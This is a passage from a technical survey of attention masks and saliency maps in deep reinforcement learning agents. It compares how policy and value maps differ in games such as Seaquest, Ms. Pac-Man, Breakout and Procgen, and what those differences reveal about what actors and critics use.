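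$$S_\pi = \tfrac12 \lVert \pi(X') - \pi(X) \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac12 \bigl(V(X') - V(X)\bigr)^2.$$

In Ms. Pac-Man, the policy's blur map lined up with one head and the value's blur map with another. The researchers concluded that the heads had specialised.

This is a comparison by eye and may not carry over to another agent. Pham and Cangelosi note that the player's own character appears under the third head in Space Invaders but under the first in Riverraid. A builder would therefore have to repeat the blur analysis for each trained agent. The blur maps already give one map per output, but the heads still show which locations the information came through. Reserving two heads for each output would make the labels permanent, but the actor and critic would each need their own memory because the LSTM mixes all the answers.

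The design doesn't seem to lower scores overall. Across 57 Atari games, the agent's median score was 407% of human performance, against 285% for a network without attention and 45% for one that had an LSTM but no attention. Those two networks used a deeper convolutional network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. Results varied widely by game. In Seaquest the attention agent reached 547% and the others less than 10%, while in Chopper Command it reached 12% and the others more than 5,000%.

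When Mott and colleagues replaced the agent's queries with learned queries that stay the same in every frame, the median score over seven games fell from 541% to 275%, although the Seaquest score rose. They trained each agent in this comparison for two billion frames, and that much training may be the largest practical obstacle to copying the design.

### One query per action

*Action Q-Transformer* (Itaya, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023) combines query-based attention with the dueling network's split into value and advantage. Three convolutional layers turn the screen into a 7 by 7 grid of 49 locations. An *encoder* then applies self-attention, in which a query from each location is applied to all the others. A value branch computes $V(s)$ from the encoder's 49 output vectors.

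The *decoder* has one query for each action. A fully connected layer computes each query from a code for the action, and each query has its own softmax over the 49 locations. An advantage branch turns the result into $A(s,a)$, and the dueling formula combines $V$ and $A$ into action values.

In Seaquest this gives 18 action maps per frame, so "up and right" can have a different map from "down and right". Mask A3C uses one policy mask for all actions, so it can't show these differences.

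The encoder map is harder to read. Each of the four self-attention heads produces a row of 49 weights for each of the 49 locations, and someone has to choose how to combine these into one picture. The encoder also has a residual connection, which adds each location's own features back after the attention step. The value branch receives all 49 results, so the oxygen gauge could affect $V(s)$ even if no other location gives it any weight.

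The decoder's attention maps affect only the advantages, but the encoder's map affects both the advantages and the state value, because the decoder gets its input from the encoder. When the decoder gives weight to a fish's location, the vector there may also contain information about the gauge.

Both kinds of attention learn from one Q-learning loss, with no actor or policy loss. With 18 actions, the dueling formula passes an error in the chosen action's value to $V$ at full strength, to that action's advantage at 17/18 strength, and to each of the other advantages at 1/18 strength with the opposite sign. A map for "up" concerns the estimated advantage of going up, and the choice of action depends on how that estimate compares with the other 17.

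Itaya and colleagues compared the Action Q-Transformer with Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent that supplied their training algorithm, on 17 Atari games. The new agent scored higher in Bowling and Breakout, among others, but lower in some harder games, including Seaquest. For such games they added a trained Rainbow agent as a teacher:

$$L = L_{\text{AQT}} + \alpha\,\bigl(Q_{\text{teacher}} - Q_{\text{AQT}}\bigr)^2.$$

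The weight $\alpha$ fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first half of the 50 million training steps. With the teacher, the agent beat Rainbow in Seaquest, Beamrider and Fishing Derby. But in Bowling and Breakout it did worse than it did without the teacher, probably because the teacher was weaker than the student would have become alone. In Chopper Command, the score improved only with a different schedule for $\alpha$.

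Itaya and colleagues concluded that their method outperforms Rainbow, but this depends on choosing the better version for each game. A builder doesn't know in advance which version is better, and has to train a Rainbow agent first to find out. The Seaquest maps in the paper come from the version trained with a teacher. They show how the student computes its action values, but the student didn't learn those values from rewards alone.

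### Separate attention in newer actor-critic agents

*SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025), an agent for simulated robot manipulation, gives its actor and critic their own attention. A pretrained detector first takes a few words, such as "robot", "cube" and "background", and draws boxes around matching objects. A second pretrained model traces the outline of each object. The agent then averages the image features inside each outline into one vector, or *token*. A frame typically yields between 5 and 25 tokens.

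The actor and the critic each have a separate decoder that attends over these tokens. The actor's decoder uses one learned query. The critic's query also depends on the action under evaluation:

$$q_{\text{critic}} = \text{MLP}(q_{\text{learned}}, a),$$

where the MLP is a small fully connected network. Training uses the standard losses of soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm common in robotics. SAC's critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, and its actor learns to prefer actions that the critic rates highly while keeping its choices varied.

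The critic's attention therefore gives a map for one state-action pair, not for the state value. Averaging the critic's maps over actions sampled from the policy would give something closer to a state-value map. The two networks are otherwise more separate than in Mask A3C. The models that produce the tokens are frozen, so the critic's loss cannot change the features that the actor receives. The critic still influences the actor by rating its actions.

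Attention over objects avoids stretching a coarse grid over the screen, but it can only highlight what the detector finds. In one episode the number of tokens ranged from 5 to 21 as parts of the robot's arm merged and split, so a drop in one token's weight may only mean that the detector found more objects. The image model also mixes information across the whole scene before the averaging, so attention to the cube may carry information about the table. Brown and Berseth credit this mixing with keeping the agent stable when an object temporarily disappears from the list.

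Brown and Berseth designed SegDAC to cope with changes in appearance. They tested it on eight tasks while changing colours, textures, lighting and camera positions. Under the hardest changes, it scored 88% higher than the best competing method. Training took about 24 hours on one data-centre GPU.

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) also describes separate attention for actor and critic, but over teammates instead of image regions, so it produces no heat map of a screen. The actor's later layers receive only the output of the attention, while the critic's also receive the original input directly. Attention weights can account for everything an output depends on only if no input bypasses the attention, so the critic's weights would be an incomplete account, as is the Action Q-Transformer's encoder map.

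### Agents with a single map

Many agents with built-in attention have only one map. Nikulin and colleagues trained theirs with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Their Free-Lunch Saliency module sits between the convolutional and fully connected layers, and multiplies the features at each location by

$$M = \ln(1 + e^{z}),$$

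where $z$ is the module's raw output. $M$ can be any positive number, so a location can be amplified as well as dimmed.

The name refers to the module's low overhead. It adds 8.9% to the parameter count, and over five training runs per game, scores were about the same as the baseline's or higher. In Seaquest, for example, the average was 2,440 with the module and 1,920 without it. However, the maps were coarse. A second version with smaller image patches gave sharper maps but averaged only 866 points in Beamrider, against 6,949 for the baseline. Most of that drop may come from summing the features over all locations, which the second version needed to fit in memory. When Nikulin and colleagues added the same summing to the coarse version, its Beamrider score fell by about half.

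Their way of drawing the map would also suit Mask A3C. They paint the whole patch of pixels that each cell depends on, with brightness set by the cell's value, instead of stretching the grid over the screen. This shows how blurry the map really is.

Nikulin and colleagues also compared their maps with the eye movements of people playing the same games. No design matched human gaze clearly better than the others, and some maps matched it worse than chance. Even a perfect match would not distinguish the actor's attention from the critic's, since a person uses the same gaze to choose actions and to judge value.

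*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) applies the mask even earlier, using a convolutional network called the Masker that comes before the rest of the agent. The Masker gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the image by these weights. The shared encoder, the actor and the critic all work from the masked image. The Masker has about 10,000 parameters, or 0.2% of the agent's total.

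In MaDi, only the critic's loss trains the Masker and the encoder, so the actor has to work with the pixels that the critic's training leaves visible. Grooten and colleagues left training the Masker on the actor's loss to future work. MaDi is based on SAC, which reduces the risk that the mask hides information the actor needs. SAC's critic takes the action as an input, so it needs most of the information that would help to rank actions. A3C's critic estimates only $V(s)$, so a mask trained on its loss alone could hide more of that information.

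MaDi's training also encourages dark masks in a way that the 2021 version of Mask A3C does not. Grooten and colleagues alter the training images at random, for instance by overlaying unrelated photographs. An irrelevant pixel then differs between copies of the same state, although the correct action value stays the same. Dimming that pixel makes the critic's estimates steadier and lowers its loss.

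Masks that work well in training can fail on new images. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) added a MaDi-style mask to an attention-based PPO agent and tested it on unseen levels of ten games. The average score rose in four games and fell in six, mostly by small amounts. In an unseen level of one game, the map highlighted areas with no apparent meaning.

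Their alternative removes connections inside the attention layers and adds a loss that limits the fraction of open paths from input to output, usually to 5%. It scored higher than the unmasked agent in all ten games, though only slightly in some. Because the loss counts paths through every attention layer, it is harder to satisfy than a simple penalty on brightness. The method still produces only one importance map, for the policy.

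Pham and Cangelosi argue that a single map is better for readers, because several heads can give inconsistent pictures of the same frame. But a single map can be consistent only because it merges what the actor uses with what the critic uses. Suppose a single mask in the shared layers highlights the oxygen gauge, and the submarine then surfaces. The actor may have responded to the gauge, or only the critic may use the gauge while the actor has learned to surface after a certain number of steps. The map looks the same in both cases, but covering the gauge would change what the submarine does only in the first.

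A builder can recover some of the distinction without retraining. For a mask $M$ in the shared layers, the products

$$M_{ij}\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial M_{ij}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\,\text{score}(a)}{\partial M_{ij}}$$

estimate how much each cell contributes to the state value and to the score of action $a$. These are gradient maps again, on a coarser grid, and they describe only small changes to the mask. But they would reveal a gauge that matters to the critic and not to the actor.

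Gradient maps and blur maps are the realistic options for an agent that is already trained, because the other designs have to be in place before training starts.

| Design | Where the map sits | What trains it | Changes the agent? | What it can distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask A3C | On separate policy and value branches | The actor's loss for one mask, the critic's for the other | Yes | Policy from state value, but not one action from another |
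| Gradient maps | Outside the network | Nothing | No | Any output from any other, including single actions |
| Blur maps | Outside the network | Nothing | No | Policy from state value |
| Query-based attention (Mott and colleagues) | Between the ConvLSTM and the LSTM | Both losses, for all four heads | Yes | Four sets of locations, which blur maps can match to outputs |
| Action Q-Transformer | Encoder for state value, decoder for advantages | One Q-learning loss, in some games with a teacher | Yes | One action from another; state value only loosely |
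| SegDAC | In separate actor and critic decoders, over objects | The actor's loss for one, the critic's for the other | Yes | Actor from critic, with a critic map for each action |
| Free-Lunch Saliency | In the layers that actor and critic share | Both losses | Yes | Neither output from the other |
| MaDi | On the pixels, before the shared encoder | The critic's loss | Yes | Neither output from the other |

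## Why choosing an action and estimating value can need different information

A policy map and a value map can differ even when both are correct. The actor's probabilities depend on how the actions compare with one another, while the critic's estimate depends on how much reward is coming overall. It helps to work out what this implies before looking at the maps, because people can think of a plausible explanation for almost any difference afterwards.

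### Two examples in numbers

Suppose Ms. Pac-Man is at a junction with a ghost on the left. Going left is worth 5 points of future reward and going right is worth 15. If the agent goes right 90% of the time, the state value is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 15 = 14. Now suppose pellets elsewhere in the maze will add 100 points whichever way the agent turns. The state value rises to 114, but going right is still better by 10 points.

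In the second example, a ball is falling towards a paddle and will land a fixed distance to its left or right. Moving towards the ball is worth 10 points and moving away is worth nothing. With the same 90% rule, the state value is 9 in both cases, but the best action is to move left in one case and right in the other.

| Scene | Value of "left" | Value of "right" | State value | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
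| Few pellets left | 5 | 15 | 14 | Right |
| Many pellets left | 105 | 115 | 114 | Right |
| Ball to the left | 10 | 0 | 9 | Left |
| Ball to the right | 0 | 10 | 9 | Right |

The pellet example works for any amount $c$. Adding $c$ to every $Q(s,a)$ raises $V(s)$ by $c$ and leaves every advantage $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ unchanged. This is why, as Wang and colleagues note, a dueling network only has to compute its advantage stream to choose an action.

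The ball example is a case of symmetry, which van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, treat formally. Let $L$ mirror the scene and let $K$ swap the matching actions. If neither the rewards nor the way the game unfolds changes under this swap, then

$$V^*(L[s]) = V^*(s), \qquad \pi^*(K[a] \mid L[s]) = \pi^*(a \mid s),$$

where $V^*$ is the value under the best possible play and $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy. Van der Pol and colleagues built networks that obey such rules, and these learned faster than ordinary ones at Pong and at balancing a pole on a cart.

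So the critic needs the distant pellets, while the actor can ignore them. In the ball example, the actor needs the ball, but every screen has a value of 9, so the critic could output that number without using the ball. A correct value map could therefore be dark where the ball is.

In real games, the actor and critic can need information from the same object. If the ball's distance varies, a far ball is harder to reach and lowers the state value, so the critic needs to know how far away the ball is and the actor needs to know which side it is on. Both maps should then highlight the ball. In Seaquest, both maps should also highlight the oxygen gauge when it is nearly empty. Correct policy and value maps may well share most of their bright regions.

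### Levels that look alike but differ in value

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gave an early description of the problem using Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. In the usual test, an agent trains on 200 levels of a game and then plays levels it has never seen.

In one of the games, Ninja, the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal that is always somewhere to its right. Raileanu and Fergus picked two levels that open with the same layout but different backgrounds. The best action is the same in both, but a trained PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With their discount of 0.999, the opening screens are worth

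$$10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51.$$

The opening layout doesn't show how long the level is, so a critic can get both values right only by recognising the level, for example by its black or blue background.

A bright patch of background in a value map could accurately show how the critic tells the levels apart, even though it looks like a fault. The same patch in the policy map would be more worrying, since the background has no bearing on where the agent should run.

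Raileanu and Fergus argue that when the actor and critic share layers, the critic's loss fills those layers with features that work only on the training levels. Their method, DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), uses two separate networks. The policy loss alone gives sparse and noisy gradients, and the actor normally relies on the critic's loss to learn useful features, so DAAC's policy network has a second output that predicts the advantage. The advantage varies less with the length of the level than value does. A variant called IDAAC also trains the policy network to learn features that don't show which of two screens came first in an episode.

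The main rival was phasic policy gradient (PPG), from Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*. PPG also has two networks, but it periodically trains the policy network to predict state values. These are average scores over the 16 games, with PPO set to 100:

| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, shared network | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
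| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC did worse than PPG on the training levels and better on unseen ones, as the argument predicts. IDAAC's further gain of 1.4 points is small next to a standard deviation of about 6 across ten runs. A more specific test replaced DAAC's advantage output with a value output but kept the networks separate. Scores on unseen levels fell, which suggests that training the actor's features to predict value hurts generalization even when the critic has its own network. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* adopts DAAC because of the same argument.

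Another piece of their evidence is weaker. They trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that, in most games, the agents with larger value errors did better on unseen levels. They read this as a trade-off caused by sharing a network. But training on more levels could easily cause both the larger errors and the better performance, since more levels are harder to memorise and give the critic more to fit. In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) studied PPG agents, whose critic doesn't share a network with the actor, and found that the critic has more trouble fitting different states at once as the number of levels grows.

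Raileanu and Fergus also changed the backgrounds of 1,000 screens, making ten new versions of each. DAAC's policy features changed less than those of PPO or PPG, but the changes in action probabilities did not differ clearly between the methods. They call this result inconclusive because several Procgen actions do the same thing. The experiment shows that the background affects the actor's features, but does not establish that it affects what the agent does.

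### The smallest representation that is good enough

Garcin and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the best features for the actor and the best features for the critic are generally incompatible. Let $\phi$ be the part of a network that turns an image into a list of features $z$, and let $\omega$ be the weights of the layers that turn $z$ into an output. They call a representation $\phi^*$ optimal for a loss $\ell$ if it meets two conditions:

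1. It loses nothing that matters: $\min_\omega \ell(\omega, \phi^*) = \min_{\omega,\phi} \ell(\omega, \phi)$.
2. Among all representations that meet the first condition, it has the fewest distinct values of $z$.

The toy problem is an assembly line. The agent sees the part specifications, the parts on the line and the part being inspected, which it must accept or reject. A correct decision earns a higher reward than a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode early.

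The optimal actor representation has two values, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The optimal critic representation has one value for each possible state value, and the state value depends on how many parts are left. If a correct decision earns 1 point and there is no discounting, the state value for a perfect inspector with three parts left is 3, whether or not the current part is defective.

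An actor that received only the critic's features could determine the length of the queue but not whether to accept the part. According to Garcin and colleagues, its best policy is to reject every part so that the episode doesn't end early.

In a picture of the line from this toy problem, the policy map should highlight the part under inspection and the specifications, and the value map should highlight the rest of the queue.

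However, the incompatibility depends on the second condition. With up to three parts left, six feature values, one for each combination of queue length and correct decision, would be enough for both outputs. A shared network with spare capacity could store both facts. Cobbe and colleagues found that a single-network version of PPG did almost as well as the two-network version, as long as the critic's gradients reached the shared layers only in occasional separate phases. But Garcin and colleagues found that PPO with separate networks beat a shared network with four times as many parameters, so lack of capacity is probably not the whole problem.

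### What trained actors and critics contain

To see what real agents extract, Garcin and colleagues used *mutual information*,

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

which is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent and grows as one becomes more useful for predicting the other. They estimated it from 4,096 time steps of play per agent. They applied it to the features $Z$ of one screen, the features $Z'$ of the next screen, the level $L$, the action $A$ taken between the two screens, and the discounted reward $V$ that the agent went on to collect. The table gives the change in each measure when PPO's actor and critic get separate networks instead of a shared one.

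| Information in the features about | Measure | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which level this is | $I(Z;L)$ | −20% | +35% |
| The reward still to come | $I(Z;V)$ | +37% | +41% |
| The action between two screens | $I((Z,Z');A)$ | +23% | −48% |
| The next screen's features | $I(Z;Z')$ | −96% | +324% |

Most of this matches the assembly line example. Whether one part is defective doesn't help predict whether the next one is, so $I(Z;Z')$ is zero for the optimal actor. It is high for the optimal critic because a queue of three is followed by a queue of two.

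The second row is surprising because the actor's features gained information about value even though nothing trained them to predict it. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the critic's advantage estimates, which steer the agent towards situations whose screens contain more information about value. The actor extracted about the same fraction of the available information as a shared network did, 90.1% against 89.3%.

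These fractions are probably more useful to someone building masks than the percentage changes. The next table shows how much of the information in the screens ends up in the features for three algorithms with separate networks, including Moon and colleagues' delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG).

| Algorithm | Level: actor / critic | Future reward: actor / critic | Action: actor / critic |
|---|---|---|---|
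| PPO | 52.3% / 88.4% | 90.1% / 93.7% | 99.9% / 85.6% |
| PPG | 75.5% / 81.6% | 94.1% / 99.2% | 100% / 90.3% |
| DCPG | 76.4% / 81.7% | 92.3% / 99.5% | 100% / 92.1% |

The critic holds more level information than the actor in all three algorithms, but the gap is 36 points for PPO and only about 5 or 6 for the others, which train the actor's features to predict value. In PPG, separating the networks raised the actor's share of level information from 70.0% to 75.5%. Every actor also retains at least 90% of the available information about future reward. The actor and critic therefore share a lot of information even when their networks are completely separate, so a policy mask that highlights something relevant to value is not evidence that the agent is broken.

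The PPO comparison changed the training schedule as well as the network layout. The shared network made three training passes over each batch of experience, while the separate actor made one and the separate critic made nine. Cobbe and colleagues had found that a separately trained policy does best, or nearly best, with one pass and that extra training helps the critic. Some of PPO's specialisation and improvement may therefore come from the schedule. The schedule might also explain why Cobbe and colleagues call shared features critical in Procgen, while Garcin and colleagues got better scores from PPO without them.

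### Why the critic holds more information about the level

A state value includes everything that is still to come in the level:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})\bigr].$$

Applying this formula to $V^\pi(s_{t+1})$, then to the state after that, shows that the current state's value depends on corridors and enemies that aren't on the screen yet. The critic can predict these from features that identify a familiar level. The actor can usually choose its next move from what is nearby.

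For the actor, level information carries a risk. Garcin and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that the average return on the training levels can exceed the average over all levels by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)},$$

where $Z_A$ stands for the actor's features, $|L|$ is the number of training levels and state values lie between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. In a game like Ninja, with at most 10 points to win and 200 training levels, features that identify the level perfectly allow a gap of up to 4.6 points. Half as much information lowers the limit to 3.3.

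This is only an upper limit, so a low $I(Z_A;L)$ doesn't guarantee a good agent. PPG's actor holds a larger share of the level information than shared PPO does (75.5% against 65.2%), yet PPG scored about 50% higher on unseen levels in Raileanu and Fergus's tests. Garcin and colleagues suggest that it matters more whether the actor learns facts about value that hold across levels, which PPG's large and varied training batches encourage.

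An experiment by Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, comes closer to showing cause and effect. They gave the critic an arbitrary number identifying the current training level and gave the actor nothing new. With a separate value output for each level, the average return on unseen levels rose by 40.8% across the 16 Procgen games. In BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot on varied terrain, giving the number to the actor as well made the return collapse. A value map for an agent whose critic receives this number would be incomplete, because the number isn't in the image.

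### From information to places

Only the assembly line example indicates where on the screen the two maps should differ. The measures describe a list of features without their locations. A critic might identify a level by its sky, its walls or the colour of one platform, and $I(Z;L)$ could be the same in each case.

The actor and critic can also need different information from the same pixels. For example, the best action may depend on which side the ball is on, while the value estimate depends on how far away it is. A single-channel mask multiplies all the features at a location by the same number, so the policy and value masks could be identical even when their branches extract different information.

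Mask A3C shares some of its layers, so it falls between the shared and the separate networks in these experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that shared features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy when the critic's loss dominates. The policy mask would then have to work with features that mostly suit the critic. Seaquest has no separate levels to memorise, so the findings about level information don't apply to it directly.

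To predict which parts of the screen matter more to the critic than to the actor, a builder has to reason from the rules of the game. In Seaquest, the display of spare lives is a good candidate. Just before an unavoidable crash, the number of spare lives determines whether the agent can earn any more reward, so the display should matter a great deal to the critic. It should rarely change the best move, because the agent should dodge a shark whether or not it has a spare submarine.

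## What the two maps have shown where they differ

In Seaquest, the two masks of Mask A3C responded to the oxygen gauge in opposite ways. When oxygen ran low, the policy mask highlighted the gauge and the submarine surfaced. Once the tank was full, the policy mask no longer highlighted the gauge. The value mask highlighted the whole gauge when the tank was full, and the highlighted area shrank as the oxygen ran down. In 2021, Itaya and colleagues described similar contrasts in two other games and drew a general rule from them.

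### Pellets, invaders and oxygen

| Game | Policy mask, and what the agent then did | Value mask as play went on |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Bright around Pac-Man, then over the remaining pellets. Pac-Man moved there and ate them. | Bright over the entire screen at the start, then over less of it as the pellets disappeared |
| Space Invaders | Bright over invaders and around the agent's own cannon, but not over the defensive walls. The agent fired and hit those invaders. | Bright over all the invaders, then over a smaller area as their number fell |
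| Seaquest | Bright over a low oxygen gauge. The submarine surfaced, and the mask was then dark over the full gauge. | Bright over the whole of a full gauge, then over less of it as the oxygen fell |

In all three games, the state value fell as the value mask shrank. Itaya and colleagues took this to mean that the agent recognised pellets, invaders and oxygen as sources of points. They concluded that the policy mask marks what contributes to the agent's current action, while the value mask marks the area that "represents the property of the game".

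The rule fits the pellet example in the previous section, where distant pellets mattered only to the critic. When only a few pellets are left, their direction matters for the next move, so it makes sense that the policy mask highlighted them. However, "source of points" describes oxygen only loosely. Apart from the bonus for surfacing with six divers, oxygen earns no points and only limits how long the submarine can keep scoring.

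The shrinking value mask is weaker evidence than it looks of what the critic relies on. The mask gives similar-looking cells similar brightness, so the bright area shrinks as Pac-Man eats the pellets, however much the critic relies on them. The same applies to invaders and to a gauge whose bar gets shorter. The falling state value does show that the critic's estimate follows the amount left, but the critic could be getting that amount from elsewhere on the screen, such as the score.

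The choice of frames could also account for some of the contrast between the two masks. Except in an experiment where they added objects to the screen, Itaya and colleagues explained the policy mask with one set of frames and the value mask with another. Their appendix shows both masks side by side in six games but doesn't discuss what the pictures show.

"Around Pac-Man" is also hard to interpret. Given the displacement that Pham and Cangelosi calculated for stretched maps, a bright patch next to Pac-Man might correspond to Pac-Man, the corridor or a nearby ghost.

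### Aiming in Space Invaders and tunnelling in Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues made a policy map and a value map for the same frame by blurring the screen. From watching their trained agent play Space Invaders, they couldn't tell whether it was picking out individual aliens or just firing at dense groups. The maps suggested that it was aiming at individual aliens. The policy map first lit up one alien while the value map was still bright over another that the agent had recently destroyed. The agent then shot at the new target, and the value map lit up there too. Greydanus and colleagues interpreted this as the critic anticipating the reward.

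It is plausible that the policy map would light up before the value map. The actor needs the alien's position to aim, but the agent can't steer the shot once it is fired, while the state value still depends on whether the shot hits. A likely reason the value map lit up later is that the critic's estimate depends on one particular alien only when a hit on that alien is likely. Before that, the next points could come from any of several aliens. Discounting can't explain the delay, because at a discount of 0.99 a reward 20 steps away still counts for 82% of an immediate one.

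The bright patch over the destroyed alien is harder to explain, because a state value shouldn't include points the agent has already received. The patch might reflect that there was one fewer alien to shoot, or the value estimate might have been slow to adjust.

This example doesn't fit the rule about lasting properties of the game. Mask A3C's value mask covered all the invaders, but the value blur map here followed a single target for a short time. Both agents use A3C and play the same game, but the two kinds of map measure different things. If a critic adds up a small contribution from every invader, its mask could be bright over all of them while its blur map is faint over each.

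The Breakout example fits the rule better. Strong Breakout agents dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces above it and scores quickly. The value map was fairly inactive at first, although Greydanus and colleagues had expected possible tunnel locations to be bright from early in the game. Twenty frames later, the map was bright over the far left of the wall and stayed that way for the next 70 frames. The researchers concluded that the agent switches into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

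The value map alone can't establish that the agent has such a mode. The critic doesn't choose actions, so its estimate could jump because the wall had become thin enough for the ball to break through soon, even if the actor had been returning the ball in the same way all along. If the actor were deliberately aiming for the tunnel, the policy map should probably highlight that part of the wall too. In a separate set of Breakout pictures, the trained agent's policy map was bright over the ball and paddle, while the tunnel appeared in the value map.

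Those pictures came from snapshots that Greydanus and colleagues saved every ten million frames of training. The Breakout agent's value map was scattered at first and later concentrated on the upper left corner, where the tunnel goes. In Space Invaders, the maps of half-trained agents centred on the shield in front of the ship, and these agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming. Fully trained agents aimed at targets, including the valuable ship that crosses the top of the screen. The Pong maps shifted only slightly, towards the ball. In general, the actor's brightest regions were very different from the critic's.

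All the frames in this comparison came from games played by fully trained agents. An untrained agent would almost never dig a tunnel, so it would be unfamiliar with frames that show a half-finished one. The tunnel would also be worth little to it, because a policy that keeps missing the ball can't use a gap in the wall. The change in the value map therefore reflects better play as well as a better understanding of the game.

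### Near and far in Ms. Pac-Man

Mott and colleagues used the same blur method on their attention agent. In Ms. Pac-Man, the policy map was bright along the path Pac-Man was about to take, and the value map was bright along longer paths Pac-Man might take later. This is probably the clearest published example of a value map covering a longer time horizon than the policy map.

In blur maps for a comparison agent without attention, the policy map was again bright right around Pac-Man, but the value map was mostly bright over the score display. The score records points already earned, but a higher score usually means that Pac-Man has eaten more pellets, so the critic can use it to estimate how far the game has progressed.

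The three agents had different value maps for the same game. One covered a screen full of pellets, one the paths ahead and one the score. Their policy maps were all bright near Pac-Man, at least some of the time. This is possibly because several parts of the screen can help predict future reward, and a critic needs only some of them. The next move depends more on nearby walls, pellets and ghosts, and nothing else on the screen can replace that information. If this is right, value maps should vary more between agents than policy maps do, but three agents and a handful of frames are too few to establish it.

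Policy maps also vary when agents play badly. Greydanus and colleagues found that several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents had policy maps that followed the corridors Pac-Man had already cleared. The agents apparently used these corridors as a substitute for Pac-Man's position. The maps were not bright over Pac-Man or the ghosts, and the agents failed to avoid the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it.

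Two other weak agents had policy maps that highlighted distant or fixed parts of the screen. In Frostbite, where the player leaps between platforms, the map was bright over the goal at the top instead of the platform where the agent needed to land. In the racing game Enduro, it was bright over far-away mountains instead of the car the agent needed to avoid. The rule that policy maps mark what matters for the present action therefore describes what a competent actor should use, and a map that breaks the rule may be a sign that something is wrong.

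### When both maps mark the same object

The maps sometimes agree. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* includes a shooting task from the game Doom, in which a monster stands somewhere along the opposite wall of a room. The agent can move left, move right or shoot. It gets 100 points for killing the monster and loses 1 point for each action. The gradient maps of the policy and the value were both bright around the monster.

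This follows from the rules of the task. If the monster is straight ahead, the agent can shoot at once and score 99. If it has to take ten steps to the side first, it can score at most 89. As with the ball and paddle in the previous section, the actor needs the target's side and the critic needs its distance. Both depend on the monster's position, and nothing else in the room matters much, so both maps should be bright there.

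The agent in this study received two versions of each frame, a blurry view of the whole room and a sharp view of the centre. The gradient maps for the sharp view focused on the monster, while those for the blurry view covered the area around it. Yet the agent relied more on the blurry view, so a tightly focused map does not show that an agent depends heavily on that input. The agent kept 60.6% of its performance when the researchers blacked out the sharp view completely, but only 41.7% when they blacked out the blurry view.

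### The conflict over the oxygen gauge

In Seaquest, the Action Q-Transformer and Mask A3C gave opposite results for when the value map highlights the oxygen gauge. In the examples from Itaya and colleagues, the Action Q-Transformer's state-value attention map highlighted fish in every frame, but the oxygen gauge only when oxygen was running out. Mask A3C's value mask covered the gauge most fully when the tank was full.

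Largely the same group of researchers made both agents, and they took both results as evidence that the agent understood oxygen. They interpreted the bright full gauge in Mask A3C as a sign that the agent recognised oxygen as a source of points. They interpreted the bright low gauge in the Action Q-Transformer as a sign that the agent "correctly recognize[d] the need to replenish oxygen". Neither pattern is strong evidence of understanding if both count as signs of it.

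A small calculation shows what a good critic should do with the gauge. Suppose a submarine earns 1 point per step, never surfaces and explodes when its oxygen runs out in $n$ steps. With a discount of 0.99, which both agents used, its state value is

$$V(n) = \frac{1 - 0.99^{\,n}}{1 - 0.99}.$$

One more step of oxygen raises this value by $0.99^{\,n}$.

| Steps of oxygen left | State value | Gain from one more step |
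|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.3 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 86.6 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 18.2 | 0.82 |

When the tank is nearly full, a small change in oxygen barely affects the state value. The same change matters about 90 times as much with 50 steps of oxygen left as with 500. A map of the critic's sensitivity to small changes should therefore highlight the gauge when oxygen is low, as the Action Q-Transformer's map did. If the submarine reliably surfaces in time, the gauge should matter even less while there is plenty of oxygen.

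But a map could also show how much the gauge contributes compared with an empty one. In this example, a full tank is worth 99.3 points more than an empty one, while 20 steps of oxygen are worth only 18.2 more. On this measure the gauge matters most when it is full, as in Mask A3C. The two value maps may both be right because they may measure different things.

The difference could also come from the designs of the two agents. In the Action Q-Transformer, fish may take up attention weight that would otherwise go to a full gauge, whereas in Mask A3C one bright cell does not make the others darker. The Action Q-Transformer's "value" map also affects the advantages, so it may partly reflect what the agent needs to choose an action. This map behaved much like Mask A3C's *policy* mask, which was also bright over the gauge when oxygen was low and dark after the submarine had refilled its tank.

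The present-action rule and the property-of-the-game rule can't determine which explanation is right, because the oxygen gauge fits both. It is a permanent feature of Seaquest and also the reason to surface at a particular moment. A better rule would predict the oxygen level at which each map is brightest.

### Choosing frames and explaining them

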